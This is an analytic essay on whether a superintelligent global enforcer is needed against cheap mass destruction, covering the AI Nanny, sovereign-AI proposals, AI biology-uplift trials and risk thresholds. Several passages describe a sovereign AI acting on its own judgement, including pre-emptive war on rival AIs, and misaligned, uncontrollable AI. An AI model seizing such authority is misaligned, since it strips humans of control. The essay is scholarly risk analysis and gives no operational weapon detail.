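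### Torres's supersingleton

Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that new dual-use technologies, those with both peaceful and harmful uses, are giving non-state actors unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars have responded that states should become a little "less liberal" and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres finds this problematic because the spread of offensive power also weakens states' ability to enforce the law.

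Torres concludes that the only plausible escape, at least as far as we can see now, is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. Torres's practical recommendation is more modest, presenting the argument as a new reason to prioritize the control problem, the problem of making sure that an AI more intelligent than people improves human well-being.

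Torres's *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), published in Nautilus, illustrates the collapse of state control for a general audience. One example, from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum, adapts the real case of a Californian who used malicious software to spy on and blackmail women and teenage girls. The FBI caught him, and he went to prison for six years. Wittes and Blum imagine the same man working from Nigeria, and note that many countries have neither the will nor the means to prosecute or extradite such offenders. In another example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three trucks carry about ten million tiny armed drones into New York. If a tenth of the drones hit their targets, three attackers would kill about a million people.

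The two examples illustrate different problems. The blackmailer escapes because police powers stop at national borders. A human-run world authority could fix that, which is what Bostrom's call for global governance is meant to do. The drone attack could happen inside one well-policed country, so it is better evidence that states might lose the ability to protect people on their own territory. But the attack is hypothetical, and police could look for a convoy of trucks full of weapons.

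Torres linked this argument to Bostrom's in the same article. Torres thinks the Panopticon sounds dystopian but may still be better than one global catastrophe after another. Torres then suggests an algorithm designed to govern fairly. Its advantage here is that people could trust it. If it ruled like a philosopher king, they would not have to worry constantly about misuse of the data it collected. *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* (2019), a podcast interview, follows a similar order, moving from the case for mass surveillance to false positives and dystopian government, and only then to benevolent superintelligent rule.

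Torres calls the proposal "fantastical" and asks whether anyone has a better idea. Torres also says the reasoning could fail if new technologies empower individuals less than expected, defence stays ahead of attack, climate change brings down civilization first, or someone thinks of a different solution. "Only plausible escape" therefore means the best idea Torres could see at the time, which is a much weaker claim than proof that nothing else could work.

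### Preventing all dangerous technology, or only rival AIs

Another group of proposals resembles these two but is meant to protect the world from dangerous AI in particular. Turchin and colleagues point out that making one AI safe is only a local solution, because somebody else can build an unsafe one. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth. They divide the proposed global solutions into four classes: no advanced AI at all, one AI that prevents the creation of others, many AIs that keep one another in check, and humans who become part of the AI.

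The "one AI" class includes several ways for a machine to become dominant. It might win a military victory for its makers, grow rich through commerce, or negotiate so well that states accept unification. Governments might also build it together in an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The AI Nanny belongs in this class, and Torres's supersingleton in effect does too, though Turchin and colleagues discuss only the AI Nanny by name.

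Turchin and colleagues also draw on a 2016 paper by Daniel Dewey about how to end the risk from an AI that improves itself very quickly. Dewey listed four strategies: international coordination, a "sovereign AI" that acts independently on a global scale, a human project empowered by AI, and a decisive advantage from some other technology. The sovereign AI is the closest of these to a superintelligent enforcer, because it acts on its own judgement. In their description of Dewey's scheme, the first AI could either stop others from being created, by pre-emptive war if necessary, or wait until another AI starts to improve rapidly and then limit the danger.

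Goertzel and Torres want protection against dangerous technology in general. Goertzel names synthetic biology and nanotechnology along with AI, and Torres worries about anything that lets small groups kill on a large scale. Dewey and Turchin's group are concerned with rival AIs. This difference affects how much power the enforcer would need. Building advanced AI may require large data centres and specialized chips, and Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there were only about 200 chip factories worldwide. An enforcer that only had to prevent rival AIs could concentrate on those factories and data centres. An enforcer that also had to prevent an engineered pathogen or an "easy nuke" might have to watch kitchens and garages.

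A machine built for the narrower job may not need to be very intelligent. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of AI Nanny:

1. A distributed surveillance system with little intelligence of its own, which enforces a ban on self-improving AI.
2. An AI that relies on a huge store of data and models, or possibly an uploaded human mind that runs at high speed as an "AI king".
3. A network of limited AIs that act as police.
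4. Goertzel's version, which they class as a form of superintelligence.

Only the last is clearly a superintelligence. They find it no easier to control than any other strong AI, and suggest that a weaker system might strike a balance between its ability to control research and people's ability to control it. So someone could support a "one AI" solution without accepting that the enforcer has to be superintelligent. But evidence that a modest system could stop rival AIs would not show that it could stop every pathogen.

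### The argument in six premises

No single author sets out the whole route from a vulnerable world to a superintelligent enforcer. Reconstructed from Bostrom, Goertzel and Torres, it has six premises:

1. People will find cheap means of mass destruction.
2. Some people will use them whatever the penalty.
3. Defences and selective restraint will not be enough.
4. Somebody must therefore stop nearly every attempt in advance, everywhere.
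5. Only a superintelligence with worldwide authority could do that.
6. The dangers of such a superintelligence are smaller than the dangers it removes.

If all six are true, humanity has strong reason to build the enforcer.

The first four don't lead to a machine by themselves, as Huemer (2020) shows in *The Case for Tyranny*. Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, presents the argument as a challenge to libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. He writes that technology keeps getting more potent and more efficient, but no harder to misuse. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Humans are so diverse that somebody among eight billion will want to, even if very few people are evil. Huemer doubts that targeted restrictions or defensive technologies would be enough, since nobody can foresee every threat.

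That leaves Huemer with a world in which humans closely monitor everyone at all times, especially government officials, so that "other people can immediately intervene". He then adds a blank fourth option to his list of solutions and asks readers to fill it in. A superintelligent enforcer could be that option, but his reasoning gives no grounds for preferring it to human monitoring.

The table shows how far each writer goes.

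| Premise | Bostrom | Goertzel | Torres | Huemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cheap mass destruction | Open question | Likely | Already under way | Expects it |
| 2. Some will use it regardless | Yes | Possible | Yes | Certain |
| 3. Defence and restraint fall short | Yes, as general protection | Yes, unless an AI Nanny enforces restraint | Expects so, but allows that defence may win | Probably |
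| 4. Stop nearly every attempt, everywhere | Yes, for general protection | Built into the design | Leans that way | Perhaps |
| 5. Only a superintelligence could | Not claimed | Tentatively | Yes, on present knowledge | Relies on people |
| 6. Its dangers are smaller | Not claimed | Suspects so | Assumes a friendly one | Not discussed |

Premises 2, 3 and 4 come from Bostrom, though he applies 3 and 4 only to someone who wants protection against every possible black ball. He supplies the idea behind premise 1 but doesn't assert the premise itself. The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if premise 1 is false. In the "safe first strike" and "worse global warming" scenarios, for instance, the danger does not come from a few malicious individuals, and watching every household for signs of a plot would not help much. Premises 5 and 6 are additions to Bostrom's argument.

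Premise 5 contains two separate claims, one about ability and one about trust. The claim about ability is that policing might need a mind that can recognize a method of attack nobody has seen before, watch billions of people at once and respond within minutes. Goertzel reasons this way when he compares the AI Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The claim about trust, which Torres makes in the *Nautilus* article, is that a human government might abuse the Panopticon's powers, while a well-designed machine would not. This second claim alone gives no reason to think that the machine must be far more intelligent than people, since fairness and intelligence are different qualities.

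Even if the job needs superhuman ability, the machine might not need authority. A superintelligent adviser could detect a plot and tell the police, who would then decide whether to act. Anyone who argues that the machine must act by itself needs a further reason, such as attacks that unfold too fast for human approval or governments that would ignore the warning. The speed argument might apply to a swarm of drones in flight. It is less convincing for a pathogen that takes a team a year to make, because the police would have months to respond.

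Premise 6 depends on the others. The enforcer's added benefit is limited to removing dangers that milder measures would leave in place. If better vaccines, controls on materials and ordinary policing would remove most of the risk from cheap weapons, the enforcer would remove only the remaining risk, but would be just as dangerous itself.

The probability that all six premises are true is the product of each one's probability given that the earlier ones are true. For illustration, if each of these probabilities is 90 per cent, the argument has about a 53 per cent chance of being sound. At 80 per cent each, the chance is about 26 per cent. A reader can therefore find every premise fairly persuasive and still doubt the conclusion.

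### Restatements from 2025

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a great deal of technological progress into a short time. The resulting challenges it lists include bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. It notes that better AI surveillance could help identify and stop bioterrorists and groups plotting a coup.

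*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways in which explosive growth could produce a global government. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree on stronger institutions to manage the change. This makes the mechanism behind Goertzel's two routes to an AI Nanny more definite, since the growth itself would upset the balance between states. However, the paper also discusses surveillance and global government as possible causes of lock-in. A world constitution could last for an extremely long time if AI helped maintain it and there were no rival states. Another challenge it lists is a takeover by whichever humans control the superintelligence.

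*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes closer to premise 5. One of its open research questions is how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable. It gives AI-enabled surveillance as an example and cites Bostrom's paper. It suggests that after a successful "US National Project", a government-led American effort to build advanced AI, people could leave this question to future superintelligent systems.

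In Torres's argument, the need for policing is the reason to build a superintelligence, whereas here the superintelligence already exists for other reasons and people ask it how much policing the world needs. It could answer that the world needs very little. But the suggestion helps only if the project succeeds, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also warns that racing through an intelligence explosion is likely to go very wrong, particularly because the resulting AI could be misaligned and uncontrollable.

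In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) raises a difficulty for the whole approach. He argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and makes dangerous technologies easier to create. On this view, even a machine that never escaped human control could help people find black balls. He adds that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

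Goertzel had noticed the same connection and was encouraged that the technologies that make an AI Nanny necessary also seem to provide the means of creating it. If Nielsen is right, the connection is also a reason for alarm, because research meant to produce the enforcer could make premise 1 true before the enforcer is ready. A world that held back from superintelligence might have fewer cheap weapons to police. The enforcer would therefore have to be working worldwide before similar systems became available to the people it was supposed to stop.

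## Is mass destruction becoming cheap, and who would attempt it?

The argument for a superintelligent enforcer begins with two claims: people will find cheap means of mass destruction, and some of them will use those means whatever the penalty. Both must be true, because the danger arises only if people who are willing to kill millions can also get the means to do it.

### Are small groups doing more damage than before?

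If technology has been giving individuals and small groups more destructive power, the harm they do should have grown over time. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson objects that nobody has shown such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

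One reader replied to Hanson that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build. That is a fair objection to measuring lethality per dollar, but the data are still missing.

Hanson's doubt about the historical trend is most damaging to Goertzel and Torres, who both describe it as already under way. It matters less for Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball could arrive suddenly. In the "easy nukes" world, a graph of deaths per attacker would have shown nothing unusual until somebody discovered how to make the weapons easily. But anyone who gives up the historical trend needs another reason to expect mass destruction to become easy. The usual candidate is biology, where a weapon could spread by itself and AI might supply some of the skill that attackers lack.

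### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring biologists on written questions. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as an organiser of a later laboratory trial recalls in a piece for the evaluation group METR (2026). But answering questions is different from getting an experiment to work.

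Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the difference directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus. They had goals but no instructions, and nobody was allowed to help them.

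The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

There were some signs that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among participants who attended nearly every session. Of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered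 participants or helped them considerably.

The trial's finding of no significant difference does not show that AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. But the participants had only eight weeks, and many didn't get much out of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

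Above all, the trial cannot show what later models do. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier of AI. The trial also cannot show how much AI helps people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist with a grudge may be a more realistic attacker than a novice, but the trial included no trained biologists.

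### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better chatbots might not help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation. The team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

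One step in the DNA task, choosing which pieces to join, needs no manual skill. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. A recount found that only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

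The others would not necessarily have succeeded 41 per cent of the time with better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But the recount shows that part of the failure came from an error that a better model could correct. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

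Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), another SecureBio team, question whether tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

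The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the participants without AI learned to keep cells alive, far more than the organisers had expected, but about 93 per cent of the same group failed to complete the three core tasks. Basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine in a long project where any serious mistake means starting again.

### What the newer models can do

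Evidence from computer-based work is much more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Scores from experts using only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI outperformed the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

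These tests have become less useful for tracking progress. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that models have become too good at many of the tasks for the results to distinguish between them. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

Current AI systems still struggle with research judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The two best systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, one-sentence hints showed that the models already had much of the relevant knowledge, so this weakness may not last.

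Automated laboratories could also remove the need for practical laboratory skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. The work shows that someone can order an experiment without having the skill to perform it, but Turner notes that it doesn't establish that novices could do anything dangerous with the system.

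There has been no large laboratory trial with 2026 models. The AI company Reflection ran a smaller test without laboratory work, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either Reflection's Beam model or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and an expert marked the plans. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85 per cent of the group's combined total.

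A result like that is relevant to how the risk should be measured, though it is weak evidence about which model is more dangerous. Trials usually report how much AI helps an average participant. If one successful attacker is enough to cause mass destruction, the most capable person willing to attack matters more than the average one, and a trial with a few dozen novices will probably not include anyone like that.

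### Thresholds and forecasts

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before such evidence exists, so some set risk thresholds and judge each model against them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

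In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. In November it judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

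The CB-1 judgement is consistent with the 2025 trial because it concerns newer models and people with some technical background, and because "could meaningfully help" is a looser standard than completing the work. It also describes what the model can do rather than what the public can get from it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

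CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, matters more for the argument about an enforcer. Known weapons have existed for decades without devastating civilization, so a black ball would probably have to be something new. The companies write these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. Judgements based on these thresholds therefore don't form the data series that Hanson wants to see.

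Forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of disaster from the laboratory evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group in the 2025 trial to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists overestimated success the most.

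Survey respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before they knew the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median would rise to 0.7 per cent.

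A constant risk of 0.2 per cent a year would add up to about 18 per cent over a century. But Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, is about 12,000 times the 100,000 deaths in these forecasts. The forecasts therefore support serious concern about pandemics, but not the claim that the world is close to a Type-1 vulnerability, in which devastation by a few willing people becomes extremely likely.

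Premise 1 would be strongly supported if the trial were repeated with current models and most novices completed a whole project, including finding the materials and setting up the laboratory. A steady rise in deaths per attacker would also support it. Success rates that stayed near 5 per cent as models improved would suggest that the remaining obstacles are physical ones that advice cannot remove. No result could refute the premise completely, because it covers everything people might ever invent. Evidence can at most show that the danger is not close, or that one route to it is harder than expected.

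### One person in a million

Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. He has no data for this, but argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would choose it. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives.

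Human motives vary so much that the fraction of people who would attempt mass destruction is probably above zero, but that variety doesn't show how large the fraction is. Today, one in a million is about 8,300 people, one in a billion is about eight, and one in a hundred billion is probably nobody. Bostrom's reasoning is consistent with all three. He compares people who would use nuclear weapons with malicious hackers, who have some of the same motives, but says the nuclear group is surely much smaller.

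The number of people who would attempt mass destruction also depends on what the weapon does. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, each attacker has to be willing to destroy a city. Many people have killed strangers for a cause and expected to die doing it, so it is plausible that some would do this. But a contagious disease that kills billions would also kill the attacker's family, followers and nation. Someone who wants revenge on an enemy or victory for a movement therefore has a strong reason not to release it. The share of people willing to release such a pathogen could be far smaller than the share willing to use a bomb, and Bostrom's single figure doesn't account for this difference.

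Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that would attempt mass destruction. Bostrom thinks the sect, like al-Qaeda, would probably have used the nuclear and biological weapons it sought. Aum had money, trained scientists and thousands of followers. Yet its attempts to spread biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. The case is good evidence that an organised group can want mass death and attract skilled people. It also suggests that, in the 1990s, motive and money were not enough to cause death on that scale.

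Aum's leader prophesied a world war that his followers would survive, and al-Qaeda had political aims and a population it claimed to defend, so neither group clearly wanted everyone dead. This fits Brewer's objection that most people who threaten mass violence want something other than destruction for its own sake. But a group could cause a global catastrophe without wanting one. It might believe its members were protected, misjudge how far a disease would spread, or carry out a threat it had meant as a bluff. The relevant number is therefore how many people would act in ways that could cause a catastrophe, including those who would not intend the full result.

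If the weapon takes a team to make, counting willing individuals is also misleading. Suppose one person in a million is willing and the work takes five people. A plotter who approached strangers would find almost nobody willing, and many of them might call the police. Such teams can form more easily inside sects and extremist movements, which have already gathered people with unusual beliefs and taught them to obey. The number of groups like Aum may therefore matter more for Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" than the number of isolated people with apocalyptic wishes.

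### How many attempts should we expect?

Premises 1 and 2 meet in a simple product:

expected attempts = population × share who are willing × share who have access

"Access" means having the skill, materials and opportunity to try. The formula holds if willingness and access are independent and everyone who has both makes one attempt. The starting case uses Bostrom's one in a million for willingness and, purely as an illustration, one in 10,000 for access, or 830,000 people worldwide. For comparison, Jia and colleagues cite an estimate of 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, though most graduates could not make a weapon.

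| Case | Population | Willing | With access | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8.3 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 56 per cent |
| Willingness ten times higher | 8.3 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 99.98 per cent |
| Willingness ten times lower | 8.3 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.083 | 8 per cent |
| Access ten times wider | 8.3 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 99.98 per cent |
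| Access ten times narrower | 8.3 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.083 | 8 per cent |
| Population ten times larger | 83 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 8.3 | 99.98 per cent |
| Population ten times smaller | 830 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.083 | 8 per cent |

The last column uses 1 − e^(−*N*), where *N* is the expected number of attempts. A tenfold change in any one factor changes *N* tenfold, which around the starting case is the difference between an unlikely attempt and an almost certain one. World population is known to within a few per cent and will not change tenfold soon. The estimated share of people willing to try could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, and technology could change the share with access by as much within a few years. If everyone had access, as in "easy nukes", *N* would be 8,300.

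Attempts can also fail. If only one attempt in 20 worked, the starting case would produce an expected 0.04 successful attacks, or about a 4 per cent chance of one. AI could therefore raise the danger both by giving more people access and by making each attempt more likely to work.

Willingness and access are probably not independent either, but it is hard to say whether assuming independence makes the estimate too high or too low. People who finish a long scientific training may have more to lose and be less likely to want destruction. But someone who already wants it has a reason to seek the training or to recruit scientists, as Aum did. If willing people were ten times as likely as others to gain access, the starting case would become the 8.3-attempt case.

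Many people could already try something terrible and almost nobody does. This is evidence that few people are willing to cause mass destruction, but it is weaker than it seems. If 100,000 people had the ability to make a devastating weapon and none of them ever tried, that would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a willing share above about one in 33,000. Ruling out a share of one in a million with the same confidence would require about three million people to have had the ability without anyone using it. No weapon of that kind has ever been within reach of so many people, so the peaceful record cannot yet show whether Bostrom's figure is too high.

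Better evidence would come from investigators' records showing how many people sought weapons of mass destruction, what they wanted, and whether they still wanted it once they understood that their own side would die. If most of them dropped the plan at that point, the share of people willing to release a global pathogen would be much smaller than one in a million. Several independent attempts to make a contagious weapon, by people with no demands, would be evidence against such a low share. Opinion surveys would help little, because at rates this low a few jokes or careless answers would outnumber the real cases.

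### Why halving the residual might barely help

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. That figure depends on how uncertain we are about the number of attackers a disaster needs. Suppose this number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale that spans *D* orders of magnitude and ends at the residual's present size. Halving the residual then shortens the scale by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, and so removes 0.3/*D* of the risk. That is 10 per cent for three orders of magnitude, 7.5 per cent for four and 5 per cent for six. Even a tenfold cut in the residual would remove only 1/*D* of the risk, or between a third and a sixth in these cases.

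Bostrom's own figures suggest that halving the number of willing attackers could do even less. The weakest weapon in his calculation lets each attacker kill a million people, so about 1,245 attackers would be enough to kill 15 per cent of humanity. If 8,300 people were willing and all had access to the weapon, halving their number would leave 4,150, more than three times as many as would be needed.

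Halving the share of people willing to attempt mass destruction reduces the risk by a much larger proportion when few people have access to the means. Suppose, for simplicity, that one attacker with a pathogen is enough to cause disaster and that every attempt works. With 8.3 expected attempts, halving the willing share lowers the chance of disaster only from 99.98 to 98.4 per cent. With 0.83 expected attempts, the chance falls from 56 to 34 per cent, and with 0.083, it falls from 8 to 4 per cent.

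Bostrom's pessimism about changing people's motives is therefore sound if mass destruction is already easy. But the laboratory evidence suggests that the necessary skill is still scarce. While it is, reducing the number of willing attackers or keeping access limited could be nearly as valuable as it appears.

### Can repression create the attackers?

The calculations so far treat the willing share of humanity as fixed. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that this is a mistake in his 2025 paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He focuses more on the experiences that put people in the apocalyptic residual than on who belongs to it, and he proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members.

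Ćirković names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and the authorities then brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. By the time she receives a message from an alien civilization, she despises humanity, and she invites the aliens to invade. He thinks totalitarian rule can produce such people in two ways. Some embrace its ideology and come to revel in destruction, while others lose faith in the world and become cynical and misanthropic.

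This matters for the enforcer because it suggests a vicious circle. Governments expand surveillance to stop a few dangerous people, the surveillance gradually becomes oppressive, and the oppression produces more dangerous people. Ćirković recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have affected. But he accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

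Whether this circle would make surveillance self-defeating depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stops a share *s* of attempts but multiplies the number of attackers by *k*, the number of successful attempts changes by a factor of *k*(1 − *s*). A system that stops half of all attempts does no good if it doubles the number of attackers. One that stops 99 per cent would still reduce successful attacks unless it multiplied the number of attackers by a hundred or more. Ćirković's argument is therefore strongest against partial or unreliable surveillance, including a system that a government is still building. A very effective enforcer could create many enemies and still reduce the number of successful attacks, but it would then have to stay that effective.

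Ćirković cites political theory and a novel in support, but no data on how often repression leads to apocalyptic violence. In the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire turned against humanity by radical environmentalism, not by a police state. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. These cases show that free societies produce such people too, though they don't refute a claim about "a significant fraction".

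Researchers could test the idea by comparing the life histories of people who planned indiscriminate mass killing with those of similar people who didn't. If the effect is real, severe persecution or immersion in a totalitarian movement should be more common among the plotters. Plots should also become more frequent after a crackdown and rarer after a country liberalizes. The comparison would be difficult because repressive governments hide some plots and invent others. It would also have to separate people who want to overthrow a government from those who want to end civilization, since repression could produce many of the first and hardly any of the second.

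## Could defences and selective restraint be enough?

Cheap weapons and willing attackers won't cause a catastrophe if the attacks do little damage or the attackers can't get some essential ingredient. The case for an enforcer therefore needs a third premise, that better defences and selective restraint would still leave the world exposed. Bostrom defends this premise only for someone who wants protection against every possible black ball, which leaves open whether it holds for the black balls people are likely to meet.

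### Choosing the order of inventions

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce dangers from nature or other technologies. The order matters because a vaccine helps far more if it arrives before the virus than after. He would speed up disease monitoring and ways of detecting secret weapons programmes. He would hesitate to improve DNA synthesis machines, and he doubts that the benefits of amateur bioengineering, such as "glow-in-the-dark house plants", justify spreading the skills.

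Scientists often reply that if they don't make a discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that if a scientist's work doesn't bring a discovery forward, it is a waste of money. If it does, even a month's delay could matter when the danger lasts until a defence is ready.

The principle requires some foresight, which the original urn doesn't allow. Bostrom therefore imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. He also imagines strings that tie some balls together, so that pulling one out drags others along.

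He also says that the principle does not solve a vulnerability in which protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or in which destruction keeps its advantage "even at technological maturity". A civilization reaches technological maturity when it has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have. Before then, a defender who is losing can hope for a better defence. Suppose that at maturity it costs $1,000 to destroy a city and $1 billion to protect one. Neither price will fall much further, so the attacker's advantage is permanent.

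This reply shows that defence might fail for good. It gives no reason to think that any particular weapon has such an advantage.

### Could someone map the urn first?

Ćirković wants to improve foresight by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Researchers would mark the dangerous branches, and people could then avoid developing those technologies. He objects that surveillance and policing deal with a dangerous invention only after it appears, and thinks it would make more sense to steer invention itself. He compares the knowledge needed to that of a good car mechanic, who can't recite the specification of every part but knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail.

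Ćirković expects critics to say that the space of technologies is too complex to map. He answers with examples of experts who wrongly declared things impossible. Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. But these examples also count against him, because they show leading experts misjudging the near future of their own fields, and a map would depend on forecasts by such people. The mapmakers also couldn't learn from past failures, as mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, because nobody has yet seen a black ball.

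The map would also have to cover combinations of technologies, because the danger of each one depends on what else is in place. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much easier to live with where there are fire-resistant materials and firefighters. A list of only 1,000 technologies contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

If the map did succeed, it would be a guide to the most destructive inventions in the world. Ćirković doesn't discuss this danger, but Bostrom warns in an endnote that risk assessment can increase risk by producing hazardous information. Nielsen gives the real example of Ted Taylor, an American bomb designer who told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a crude nuclear bomb so simple that he didn't want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out the design. Fortunately, the bomb also needed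 plutonium, which is hard to make and controlled by governments.

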